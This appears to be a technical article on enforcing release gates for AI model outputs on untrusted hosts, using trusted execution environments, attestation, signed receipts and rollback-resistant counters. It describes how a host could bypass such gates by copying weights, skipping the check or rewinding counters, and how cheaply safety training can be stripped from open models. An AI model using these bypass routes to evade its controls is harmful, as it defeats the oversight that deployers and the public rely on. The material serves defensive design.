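# Controlling the Release of AI Model Outputs When the Host Is Not Trusted

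## What does it mean to control a model's output on someone else's computer?

Output control means deciding whether each answer an AI model produces may leave the system or be acted on. Companies that offer language models routinely do this with a filter that checks the answer, or a small classifier that checks the model's internal state as it generates text. The user then gets either the answer or a refusal. This assumes that whoever runs the computers wants these checks to work. But companies often run their models on servers rented from a cloud provider or on a customer's own machines. Whoever runs those machines could switch the checks off, and neither the company that built the model nor the person reading the answer would necessarily notice.

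### The parties and the path of a request

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running models on protected hardware, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model and holds its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The data owner sends a prompt and wants an answer. The service provider supplies the computers the model runs on, which makes it the *host*, the party that controls those computers, including their operating system and physical hardware.

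A *release gate* is the component that decides whether an output may pass. A *consumer* is the person, program or institution that receives an output and may act on it. The consumer may not be the person who typed the prompt. For example, a patient may request a medicine through the model, and a pharmacy may receive the output and dispense the medicine. An *outsider* is anyone else who might get hold of the output.

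When a user sends a request, the prompt leaves their device encrypted and reaches the host, which passes it to a machine that has the model loaded. The model computes an answer, and the gate (if there is one, and if it runs) examines it. The host's network then carries the answer to the consumer, who reads it and may act on it. Nearly everything between the first step and the last happens on the host's equipment. Encryption in transit does little to protect the data there because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the computation needs direct access to the prompt and the weights and produces an unencrypted answer. On an ordinary rented server, the host's hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and write all of the memory that holds them.

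### Two cases, two guarantees

One example is an assistant that drafts prescriptions for a pharmacy system. In January 2026 Utah began letting a similar system, a chatbot from the company Doctronic, renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the country to give an AI system a legal part in such decisions. The chatbot asks about the patient's history, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a local pharmacy. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, human doctors reviewed every order in the program's initial phase, and the company expected to drop that review soon. If such an assistant ran on an untrusted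 host, it might draft a prescription for ten times the right dose, but the draft would cause harm only when a pharmacist filled it.

The other case is a hosted model that could give hazardous instructions. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) gives the example of an operator who must refuse to release working instructions for breaking into computer systems. The harm comes from the wrong person reading the text, so a check made after they have it is too late.

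The cases call for different guarantees. *Containment* guarantees that no unapproved output becomes readable outside the protected area. *Acceptance control* guarantees that no consumer who follows the rules relies on an unapproved output. Neither guarantee implies the other. The host could invent a prescription and send it to the pharmacy under the model's name even if containment of the prescription model were perfect, and it could read every draft even if acceptance control at the pharmacy were perfect.

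A host can do four things to an output, and they matter very differently in the two cases.

| What the host does | Prescription assistant | Hazardous-instructions model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the output and leaks it | The patient loses privacy, but the dose is still right | This is the harm itself |
| Alters or replaces it | 5 mg becomes 50 mg | Little changes: the host can only substitute text it already had |
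| Skips the check | An unexamined draft reaches the pharmacy | Unexamined instructions reach a reader |
| Withholds it | The patient goes without medicine | Legitimate users lose the service; nobody learns anything dangerous |

Withholding is the only one of these that no design on the host's own machine prevents. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one kind of protected processor, that nobody can enforce availability against an adversary who controls the power switch.

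### The reference monitor, and why owning the machine defeats it

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what a trustworthy gate needs. The US Air Force, for which Anderson wrote the report, wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

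Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell machine of the day, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the check would not meet the requirements either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

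Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their system holds back text until a declared set of checks on the model's internal activity has finished, and refuses the request if a check fails to run. On a small open model, one such policy cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 39.4% to 3.3%. They also showed how much depends on always running the right check. Serving software processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the researchers removed the bookkeeping that keeps each user's evidence with that user's request, the system released 878 harmful responses that the same policy otherwise refused, even though nobody had attacked the system.

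That was with an honest operator. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator and every component of the serving system can be trusted. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026), which describes a gate to keep AI tutors from giving away answers to exercises, similarly assumes that all candidate output reaches the gate. These assumptions are reasonable when the threat is a user who types clever prompts, but a dishonest host violates them.

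Anderson's 1972 concept had the same limit. Anderson had a malicious *user* in mind and noted that the concept presupposes physical security for the machine. A host that owns the machine can start a second copy of the model without the gate, so the gate is no longer always invoked. It can also edit the gate's code, its threshold setting, or its memory while it runs, so the gate is no longer tamper-proof. The gate can still be short enough for anyone to study, but studying it doesn't establish that the host is running it. Anderson did worry that hostile suppliers might plant "trap doors" in an operating system, and the remedy was to have cleared staff write the critical parts in a secure environment. That remedy is available to an air force but not to a pharmacy that buys answers from a rented server.

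The remaining options are to move the gate somewhere the host's software cannot reach, or to have the consumer demand evidence before accepting any output. Both kinds of design use the same few tools.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the pharmacy has the hash of the approved prescription, it can detect a changed dose by hashing the prescription it receives and comparing the two hashes.

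But the host could change the dose and send a new hash along with it. A *digital signature* lets the recipient detect this. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing a message requires the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The signer usually signs the message's hash. The host can still destroy the message or its signature, but it cannot make a valid signature for different text.

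The host can still send an old signed output. Last month's approved prescription has a valid signature, and the host could present it again today. To prevent this, the pharmacy sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used only once, with its request, and the signer includes that number in what it signs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) explains that this shows the signature was made after the pharmacy generated the nonce, but gives only a rough time because the signed facts may be older than the signature. A signed timestamp would be more exact, but many protected environments have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the host.

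### Protected hardware and measurement

Signatures help only if the host, which owns the computer, cannot obtain the private key. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to protect code and data from the machine's operator. In AMD's version, which Asad and colleagues explain in detail, a separate small processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data before sending it to main memory and decrypts it on return, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets ciphertext. If the hypervisor swaps memory pages or restores an old one, the hardware raises a fault. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, which are separate devices, so the protected area has to include those too. The design also relies on the host not to attack the chip physically, and researchers have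 shown such attacks to be practical.

The consumer still needs to know what is running inside. The answer is a *measurement*, the hash that identifies the code loaded into a TEE. On AMD's hardware the chip builds it up page by page as it loads the virtual machine:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each digest goes into the next, so the final measurement depends on every byte and on the order of loading. Changing a single instruction in the gate therefore changes the measurement.

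The measurement stops at launch, however. It does not cover files that the program reads from disk afterwards or code that it downloads, and for AI models this is no small exception. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the protected program be a generic loader, which fetches encrypted weights and can run many different models. The measurement then identifies the loader and leaves open which model it loaded. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) fills the gap with a further signature made inside the TEE:

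model signature = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

The protected program hashes the weights once at startup, and for each request it makes another signature that ties the input and output to that model. If a gate reads its rules or classifier from disk, the host can swap those files without changing the measurement unless the measured code also checks their hashes.

### Checking one attestation

*Remote attestation* is a hardware-signed statement identifying the code running in a TEE. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), published by the internet's main standards body, names the roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares the evidence with known-good reference values and issues a result. The *relying party* uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send health records to the attester. The arrangement is *fail-closed*, meaning that the relying party treats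 the attester as non-compliant by default and denies access if there is no result.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. The attester can send it, get back a signed result, and show that result to anyone who asks, as a traveler shows a passport. Or the relying party can receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier, as an employer runs a background check. A pharmacy could also verify the evidence itself. Its check of an AMD machine would go roughly as follows, based on the procedure in Asad and colleagues.

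1. The pharmacy's system sends a fresh nonce to the program in the TEE.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the chip for a report. The chip puts that hash in a 64-byte field, adds the measurement, the firmware version and various settings, and signs the whole, about a kilobyte of data.
3. The host delivers the report and the public key. The pharmacy reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and fetches the matching certificate from AMD.
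4. The pharmacy checks the chain of certificates: AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for this chip's key. It compares the root with a copy it stored beforehand, since otherwise an attacker on the network could supply a counterfeit root, and it makes sure AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
5. It verifies the signature on the report with the chip's public key.
6. It reads the contents. Does the measurement equal the expected one? Is debugging off? Is the firmware recent enough? Does the 64-byte field match the hash of the public key and today's nonce?

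If everything matches, the pharmacy opens an encrypted connection with that public key and knows that the other end is inside the TEE. Step 6 matters because after step 5 the pharmacy knows only that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip, and a host can easily run the wrong program on a genuine chip. To provide the expected measurement, someone the pharmacy trusts must build the program from its source code and get the same result byte for byte. A single timestamp embedded in a file is enough to prevent a match.

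Model owners can run the same check. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses Intel's equivalent hardware. The owner verifies the service before handing over the key to its model adapter (a small set of weights that customizes a larger model), and the client verifies the service before sending a prompt. Neither has to rely on the other's check. The service returns the answer only over the client's connection.

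### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid report establishes that a genuine chip, with a stated firmware version, launched a particular set of bytes, and that the program supplied particular data for the report. It does not establish that the program is safe or correct. Asad and colleagues call the measurement an identity, not a statement about behavior, because a program with a back door also has a measurement, which the chip will report accurately. If the prescription gate has a bug that lets through a tenfold dose, attestation will still confirm to the pharmacy that the gate is genuine. The report also does not cover what happens after launch, when an attacker may exploit a flaw in the running program. Reading the source code can narrow these gaps. With closed-source code, the consumer learns only that a specific binary is running and must trust the vendor about the rest.

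Attesting a platform is also different from approving an answer. Das (2026) writes in *Beyond Attestation*, an individual's draft submitted for discussion among internet engineers, that "Computation is not authority to release." Das observes that systems typically attest the platform when a session or workload begins, and not again for each output. A pharmacy that checked the measurement at nine in the morning knows that the right program started. It can conclude that the model's draft arriving at noon passed the gate only if that program can't send out anything the gate hasn't approved. If the draft has meanwhile gone through a database or another company's server, the pharmacy needs an *approval receipt*, a signed record tying that one output to the check that approved it.

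## Which attacks call for a check at the host, and which for a check at the consumer?

The right place for a check depends on who might cheat and when the harm happens. A pharmacy that demands a valid approval receipt is well protected against a dishonest host but not against its own dishonest pharmacist. A gate on the host's machines can keep exploit code from a user who asks for it, but only if the host does not tamper with the gate.

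A host counts as dishonest here if anyone in control of its machines is dishonest, even if the company itself means well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area, and they point out that a hacker or an insider could gain that control.

| Who is dishonest | Harm comes from acting on the output (prescriptions) | Harm comes from reading the output (hazardous instructions) |
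|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but someone is careless | Either place works, and each catches the other's lapses | An ordinary gate at the host; a check by the consumer usually comes after the reading |
| The host | The consumer, who can refuse anything that lacks evidence the host cannot forge | A gate in protected hardware at the host, with the weights locked in too; any later check leaves the host holding the text |
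| The consumer | An ordinary gate at the host, or a check by the next honest party, since this consumer will skip its own | An ordinary gate at the host, which the host is willing to run |
| Both together, or one party in both roles | Only a check by a later party who is not in on it | A gate in protected hardware, with the weights locked in; nobody outside it wants to enforce anything |

The third row describes the ordinary commercial chatbot, where the company wants its filter to work and some of its users don't. Nobody in the top row is trying to remove the filter, but it still prevents accidents when a model's safety training has been weakened. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that a company can cause this weakening just by training the model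 further on harmless data. Three arguments support the cells where somebody is trying to remove the filter.

### A host that can read the text can leak it

Suppose the gate works perfectly but runs in memory that the host can read.

1. To judge an answer, the gate needs the answer in readable form, so the model must produce it before the gate decides.
2. While the text sits in that memory, the host can copy it.
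3. The host keeps its copy whatever the gate decides, and whatever the consumer later refuses.
4. Containment has therefore failed.

A filter that blocks the prompt before the model starts would leave no output to copy, but a host that controls the filter can let the prompt through. Computing on encrypted data would hide the text but does not by itself stop a malicious server from returning wrong results, as *Cerium* (2025), a system for such computation, acknowledges.

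The gate for the hazardous-instructions model has to sit between the model and any memory the host can read, because the host could misuse the instructions once it had read them. This placement matters little for the prescription assistant, since the pharmacy can still refuse to fill a bad draft that the host has read.

Even when a gate inside protected hardware checks each answer, the host may be able to read the answers it approves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, the service provider decrypts the user's prompt and passes it into the protected area, and the answer comes back the same way. In the other, only the user and the protected program can decrypt anything. Both preserve containment, because the host cannot read any output the gate has not approved. But approval is often meant for one reader. If the gate releases exploit code to a vetted security researcher,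 the host should not be able to read it, so only the second arrangement is suitable.

Many published systems assume that the host may observe the computation but will follow the protocol. *SpliTEE* (2026), which splits a model between protected hardware and ordinary graphics processors, assumes that the processors compute exactly as specified while the provider watches. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) makes a similar assumption, because cloud providers have money and reputation at stake and so are unlikely to depart from the protocol. That may well be true of large providers. A proof of security against such a host is useful for hazardous text, where the host only has to read the output for the attack to succeed. It is almost no use to the pharmacy, which needs protection against a host that changes a dose.

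### A host that can use the weights can skip the gate

Putting the gate inside protected hardware prevents the host from seeing any unapproved answer from that copy of the model, but the host has another way to get unapproved answers.

1. An answer depends on the weights, the prompt and the software that runs the model.
2. Anyone can write a prompt, and the software is largely standard and often public, as *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* notes. The weights are the only scarce part.
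3. A host with a readable copy of the weights can therefore run the model on another machine, with no gate, and ask it anything.

The weights need the same protection as the gate. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key server releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation from the protected program. For containment, the key must go only to a program that includes the gate. The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend has no gate. If the key server accepts that loader alone, the weights stay secret, but the host can still feed the genuine loader any prompt and have the answer delivered.

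It also matters who runs the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is the convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could take over the model owner's administrator account, find the encrypted weights in storage, edit one access policy and decrypt them. The owner can instead run a key server on its own machines, or generate the key inside the protected area and never let it out, but both are harder to build.

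People disagree about how far AI companies should distrust their hosts. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, Habryka starts from the premise that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protecting certain models from "corporate espionage teams". Habryka argued that this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives can get physical access to the machines. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Anthropic staff replied that the policy did not cover this threat, because it excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. They also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

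Much of the exchange was about whether a cloud company's employee is an "insider" under Anthropic's policy. The answer makes no difference to output control, because anyone at the host who can extract the weights can run the model without its gate. Anthropic has since replaced that policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new one commits the company to keep classifier guards, access controls and security controls together once its models pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Combining them is right, since a classifier guarding one copy of a model has no effect on a leaked copy. Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, made a similar point when he called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in announcing a conference talk on AI that finds security bugs.

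If a host steals the prescription assistant's weights, the harm is again limited. The model's owner loses valuable property, but no patient receives a wrong dose. The host can draft ungated prescriptions but can't produce valid receipts for them, so a pharmacy that requires receipts will refuse them.

### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing the weights gives every host a usable copy, so the model can no longer be contained. Tse and colleagues say that anyone with the weights can trivially disable a guard model that screens prompts and answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about content filters and adds that the best downloadable models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

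Training the model to refuse is a weak substitute for an external check. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that needed about a hundred examples to remove such training. A third team removed it from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that the safety training stays in place, but removing it is far cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can undo the removal.

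The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip out safeguards, and focuses mainly on highly motivated ones. This does little to limit the danger, Tse and colleagues explain, because a single capable team can strip a model and upload the result for everyone else to download. A stronger limit, which they also point out, is that the largest models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run, so for now the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

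A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must apply its safeguards before publication. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, starting with tests by vetted security partners in controlled settings, followed by wider access and an online service, and finally the full weights. A release gate could have worked at every stage except the last. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses, but note that a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. Making a trained model forget hazardous material is a weaker defense, and researchers have broken the best such methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

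Acceptance control still works after the model is published. The pharmacy could keep relying on signed receipts even if anyone could download the prescription model, because having the model doesn't give someone the key that signs them. However, the rule has to be to accept only outputs that carry a good mark, such as a signed receipt, rather than to reject those that carry a bad one. Tse and colleagues observe that people who run a model themselves can leave off or remove the hidden marks that identify AI-written text, so a rule that rejects marked outputs fails.

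### A consumer who wants the output will not check it

Consumer-side enforcement is a rule that the consumer applies to itself, on its own equipment, after the output has arrived. The consumer can tell from a missing receipt that nobody approved the text, but can still read it. Someone who wants working exploit code will read it with or without a receipt. If the host is willing to send it, only a gate in hardware that neither party controls could stop the exchange.

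A consumer's check is useful when relying on a bad output would hurt the consumer. It normally would hurt a pharmacy, which could lose patients and its license. But a pharmacy that wants to sell opioids and has an arrangement with the host will skip the receipt check and fill whatever arrives. Even a flawless gate at the host would not stop this, since the two can write the prescription themselves.

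When the nearest consumer ignores the rules, the check has to move to the next one who follows them. For example, an insurer that pays only against a valid receipt might stop a fake-prescription scheme if it is not part of the scheme itself. In a cash sale there may be no such consumer, and for hazardous text the check cannot be moved to a later consumer.

The host and consumer can also be the same party, as when a hospital runs a model on its own servers, and then they need no arrangement to collude. *Amulet* (2025) is designed to keep a model secret when it runs on the user's own device. The device downloads the model encrypted, the decryption key goes only into the device's protected area after attestation, and the user gets back only the final answer, such as a label without the model's confidence scores. A gate against hazardous instructions would also have to run in that protected area,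 on a device owned by the person it is supposed to restrain.

### Whom the published designs distrust

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) separates these threats more carefully than most papers do. Its system runs small models, which might analyze a heart trace or spot a pedestrian, on cheap chips. It has four parties: the model's provider, the device, the consumer who requests a result, and a verifier who validates the result before anyone uses it. The paper defines two adversaries, one who wants to steal the model and one who wants to pass off a forged result. Both may control the device's ordinary software and the consumer, but only the first may also control the verifier.

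Secrecy has to hold against everyone downstream, whereas a guarantee that results are valid only makes sense for someone who wants to know whether they are. An adversary who controlled the verifier would not need to fool it, and could just declare the forgery valid. Containment and acceptance control differ in the same way. Kiri and colleagues separate the consumer from the verifier, which allows for the case of the corrupt pharmacy, where the pharmacy is the consumer and the insurer is the verifier.

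The chip's protected part signs a record of each run:

proof = Sign(code, counter, model identity, settings, output, provider's key)

The verifier can check this without seeing the heart trace. The counter prevents anyone from reusing an old result. The provider also limits how many times a consumer may run the model, because someone who can query it without limit can build a good imitation and so get around the protection of the weights. In tests, the chip rejected a replayed request, a request over the limit, and one with a forged link to the model. The code that everyone has to trust is 1,523 lines long, compared with 34,865 for a design that puts all the inference software in the chip's most protected area. The smaller size goes some way toward meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the monitor completely.

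The choice of cryptography can depend on which parties are distrusted. Signing takes the chip about 230 milliseconds, on top of a run of about 1.2 seconds. Using a secret key shared between chip and verifier would be faster, but a verifier who holds that key can also forge proofs. Kiri and colleagues note that verifiers who distrust one another could not use such a scheme. If a thousand pharmacies shared one key, any of them could forge approvals that the others would accept.

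*VECODI* does not check whether an output is acceptable. The provider, whom everybody trusts, writes the code that runs the model. If the provider built a release gate into that code, the proof would also cover the gate.

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* no party has to trust another with its secrets. The cloud operator may control the host, the storage and the network. The client must not learn the owner's private adapter, and the owner must not see the client's prompts or answers. Since both rely on the same protected program, each needs to be sure that an attestation was made for its own connection and its own role. The program therefore puts this value into the hardware's report:

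SHA-512(protocol, nonce, connection's public key, session, role, program identity, hash of the boot log)

The role entry prevents anyone from passing off a message meant for the client as one meant for the owner. When the researchers altered the program but kept its old name, both parties' checks rejected it, so the owner did not release its key and the client did not send any input.

The base model in this system is public, so it needs no secrecy, but a host can still change the answers by swapping it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's file just after the program had checked its hash. All 180 outputs changed when the program then reopened the file by name, and none changed when it used the bytes it had already checked. A gate would fail in the same way if it checked its classifier's hash and then loaded the classifier from a disk the host can write to. Using the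 checked bytes or a read-only disk image prevents this.

The protected service took about 0.94% longer than the same model without the service, but both ran inside Intel's protected hardware, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the hardware itself. The rented machine also reported its platform security version as out of date. A strict policy rejected that status, and the researchers had to accept it explicitly to run their main experiments.

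Because of the mutual distrust, the owner can't see the answers and so can't review them afterwards for misuse. If the adapter could give hazardous instructions, the gate would have to run inside the protected program, and the client would have to approve that program, gate included, before sending a prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a similar check for a different harm that comes from reading an answer, the exposure of private inputs. Several parties supply these inputs, a second model inside the protected area judges whether the answer leaks any of them, and a signature ties that verdict to that answer.

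Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) also treat the developer as untrusted in *KNOX*, a test environment in which regulators observe an AI agent before it goes on the market. The design assumes an untrusted server, keeps the weights hidden from regulators, and doesn't require them to take the developer's word for how the agent behaved. A monitor in protected hardware blocks any action that is not on a list drawn up for the task, and records each decision in a form that several regulators can check independently. Kiri and colleagues trust the provider because, they argue, it chooses the model anyway and so gains nothing by forging a result. That is reasonable when the question is whether the right model ran. But a pharmacy also wants to know whether the company that built the prescription assistant wrote an adequate gate, and the company has its own interest in the answer.

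## How does a release gate work inside protected hardware at the host?

The gate runs in the same trusted execution environment as the model and checks each answer before it is encrypted and sent out. The model may produce any text, but the text stays in protected memory until the gate approves it, and the host handles only ciphertext. This works only if every answer passes through the gate, so all other ways out of the protected area have to be closed. If the gate also enforces limits over time, its record of past releases has to stay intact even though the host can restart the machine at any time.

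### From encrypted prompt to encrypted answer

*OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype for private use of cloud models, implements most of the path a request would take. It runs a small open model, Llama-3 8B, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, both in their protected modes. With a gate added at step 5, a request would go through the following steps.

1. At startup the protected machine creates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and a joint attestation of both processors covers the public key.
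2. The machine fetches the encrypted weights. The model owner's key server checks the attestation and releases the decryption key, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design.
3. The consumer's software also checks the attestation. It combines its own key with the machine's public key to derive a session key, and encrypts the prompt with that.
4. The host's gateway forwards the ciphertext. The machine decrypts the prompt and the model computes an answer, which so far is only a candidate.
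5. The gate checks the candidate. If the check fails or does not finish, the machine discards the candidate and puts a fixed refusal in its place.
6. The machine encrypts the result with the session key, wipes what it kept from the request, and gives the ciphertext to the host to deliver.

*OpenPcc* itself has no step 5. It protects users' data from the cloud provider, and its threat model leaves out jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). It adds a single-digit percentage to the graphics processor's computing time per request, not counting the slowdown from the protected modes or the work a gate would do.

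Step 3 also assumes that whoever sends the prompt will read the answer. If a patient sends the request but a pharmacy receives the prescription, the machine has to encrypt to the pharmacy's key, and a dishonest host could substitute its own. The program therefore has to get the pharmacy's key from a source the host cannot edit, such as a list whose hash is built into the measured code.

Where the gate can run depends partly on the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which the graphics processor decrypts the prompt and encrypts the answer with a key that only it can use, while the main processor only forwards ciphertext. The gate has to run on the graphics processor, because nothing else can read the answer. In another arrangement, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the data and exchanges it with the graphics processor over an encrypted link, so the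 gate can be an ordinary program on the main processor. The H100 machine in *OpenPcc* works this way.

### Closing the other ways out

A gate on the network connection achieves nothing if the same text can leave by another route. *OpenPcc* says that the hypervisor, the host's operating system kernel, the telemetry pipeline and the administrative interfaces can each expose a user's data on their own.

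| Way out | How an answer could leave | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | The hypervisor reads the memory of the virtual machine | The processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never gets |
| Direct memory access (devices reading memory without going through the processor) | A device copies the answer, or the host reads the traffic between the two processors | An encrypted link, and device settings that the attestation covers |
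| Debugging and measurement | Breakpoints, memory dumps or performance counters expose the computation | The hardware disables them while it computes |
| Logs and telemetry | The protected program writes text into a record that the host collects | Measured code that never writes prompts or answers there |
| Cached state | The host obtains the model's stored intermediate results, from which researchers have reconstructed prompts | The program wipes them before the response leaves |
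| Links between graphics processors | A large model spread over several chips sends intermediate results between them | Protection on those links, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of scope |

Logs are a separate problem because encrypting memory does not stop the protected program from writing text to them. If an engineer adds a line of code that records slow requests in full, the program itself sends that text to the host. Attestation identifies the new code but does not establish whether it is safe, so someone has to read the code before telling consumers and key servers to accept it. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* describes a system with the same weakness, and the stated guarantee excludes any output channel that the system does not log.

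A restricted output can also bypass the gate if only some outputs have to pass through it. Das describes a compromised serving program that labels a restricted output as ordinary and sends it down the unrestricted path, so the gate never checks it. The remedy is to assign the label inside the protected area or, more simply, to send every output through the gate.

As Das notes, an attestation field that reads "other exits closed" is meaningful to a consumer only if it rests on evidence about the parts that close those exits, including the firmware, the memory-access settings and the debugger configuration.

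### Authority for one release

Das's September 2026 draft describes the approval step in unusual detail. It covers *sensitive model information*, which is anything a provider restricts more tightly than the ordinary answer, such as the full set of probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. Someone who collects enough of this information can train an imitation of the model more cheaply than from answers alone. Das calls the five-part design an *execution-finality* architecture because a release takes effect only at one final, controlled boundary.

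- The *candidate release* is the computed information together with a description of what would happen to it: which model produced it, who asked, what class of output it is, how much there is and where it would go.
- *Protected validation* compares that description with the policy and with what has gone out before.
- *Rollback-resistant state* is the record of what has gone out. Restoring an old copy of the software must not restore permission that someone has already used.
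- The *release authority* is a permission that fits this candidate, or a narrowly defined group of releases, and nothing else.
- The *finality sink* is the first controlled boundary at which the information becomes usable outside. It verifies the authority again and blocks the release if anything fails to match.

In the code that accompanies the draft, the authority is a keyed hash, which only someone holding the secret key can compute:

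authority = HMAC(key; candidate's hash, reservation number, model, output class, destination, epoch, scope, quantity)

Changing one word of the output changes the candidate's hash, so the old authority no longer matches. The *epoch* is a number that the operator advances to cancel outstanding permissions, for instance after a break-in. An early version of the code checked the epoch only when it issued an authority, so an authority from epoch 7 still worked after the epoch advanced to 8. The sink now rereads the current epoch at release.

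The destination matters for the same reason the pharmacy's key does. Das suggests identifying the destination by something like a public key, since a network address may not single out the authorized recipient. A host that controls the routing could send traffic for that address anywhere.

These checks determine who may receive what, and how much of it, but not whether the output is dangerous. To block hazardous instructions, the validation step would also need a content classifier, and a gate for prescriptions would need to check the dose.

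### Release 100, attempted release 101

Das illustrates the design with a partner company that may receive at most 100 detailed probability responses. The protected counter stands at 99 when the model computes another response. This response is held as a candidate while the validator checks the model, output class, destination, epoch and remaining allowance. The validator then moves the counter to 100, and the sink verifies the authority for this response before releasing it.

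The partner then requests one more response. The model may well compute response 101, but the allowance is used up, so the validator issues no authority to release it and the response never leaves the protected hardware.

Suppose the attacker now restores an old snapshot of the virtual machine, in which the ordinary software has counted only 20 releases. The protected counter still reads 100, so the gate stays closed. If the gate relied on the software's count instead, the attacker could get another 80 responses each time they restored the snapshot. Resending the authority for release 100 also fails, because the protected state shows that it was already used.

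Concurrent requests can cause a gate to exceed its release limit. If two requests arrive when only one release remains, a gate that reads the counter for both before updating it for either will approve both. Das's design checks the allowance and reserves a unit of it in one indivisible step, so at most one of the two requests succeeds.

### Keeping a count that the host cannot rewind

If a gate judges each answer by itself, the host gains nothing by rolling it back to an earlier state, because the gate stores no history. But many sensible policies depend on history. A prescription may allow three renewals, and if the host rolls the gate back to before the third, the gate will approve an extra one. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* considers students who extract a solution in small pieces over several turns, which a gate can detect only if it keeps a record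 of the earlier pieces.

Even a policy about single answers may need a limit on attempts. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes one harmful answer in 30, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one harmful answer gets through in 100 attempts is 1 − (29/30)^100, or about 97%. A cap of five attempts would lower this to about 16%, but the host can get around the cap if it can rewind the count.

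It is hard to keep the count where the host can't reset it. AMD's hardware detects when a hypervisor restores an old page of a running virtual machine's memory, but the count also has to survive a restart, and the host controls the disk. Encrypting the file doesn't stop the host from replacing it with an older encrypted copy, which is still valid. The host can also start two copies of the same virtual machine from one saved state, each with the full remaining allowance.

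The count therefore has to be kept either in hardware that can't roll it back or by a party other than the host. Das leaves the choice open and requires only that nobody can use the same permission twice. Checking a remote counter for every answer would be slow, so a central authority could hand out separate allowances in advance. Four machines might get 25 releases each. Copying one machine would then put at most its 25 releases at risk, though the hardware would still have to stop the copy from using them again.

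If the machine crashes after reserving a release but before delivering it, restoring the permission might allow a double release, and cancelling it might leave a patient without medicine. Das's code cancels the permission. For prescriptions, it might be better to resend the identical document under its original number, so the pharmacy could recognize a duplicate.

Counts also create an allowance that attackers can exhaust. If two customers share an allowance, one can use it up to shut the other out, so Das recommends a separate allowance for each customer where possible.

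### How far the draft goes

The Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted Das's draft, which expires in March 2027 unless Das renews or replaces it. Das also lists seven published patent applications on related ideas, which could affect anyone who wants to build the design.

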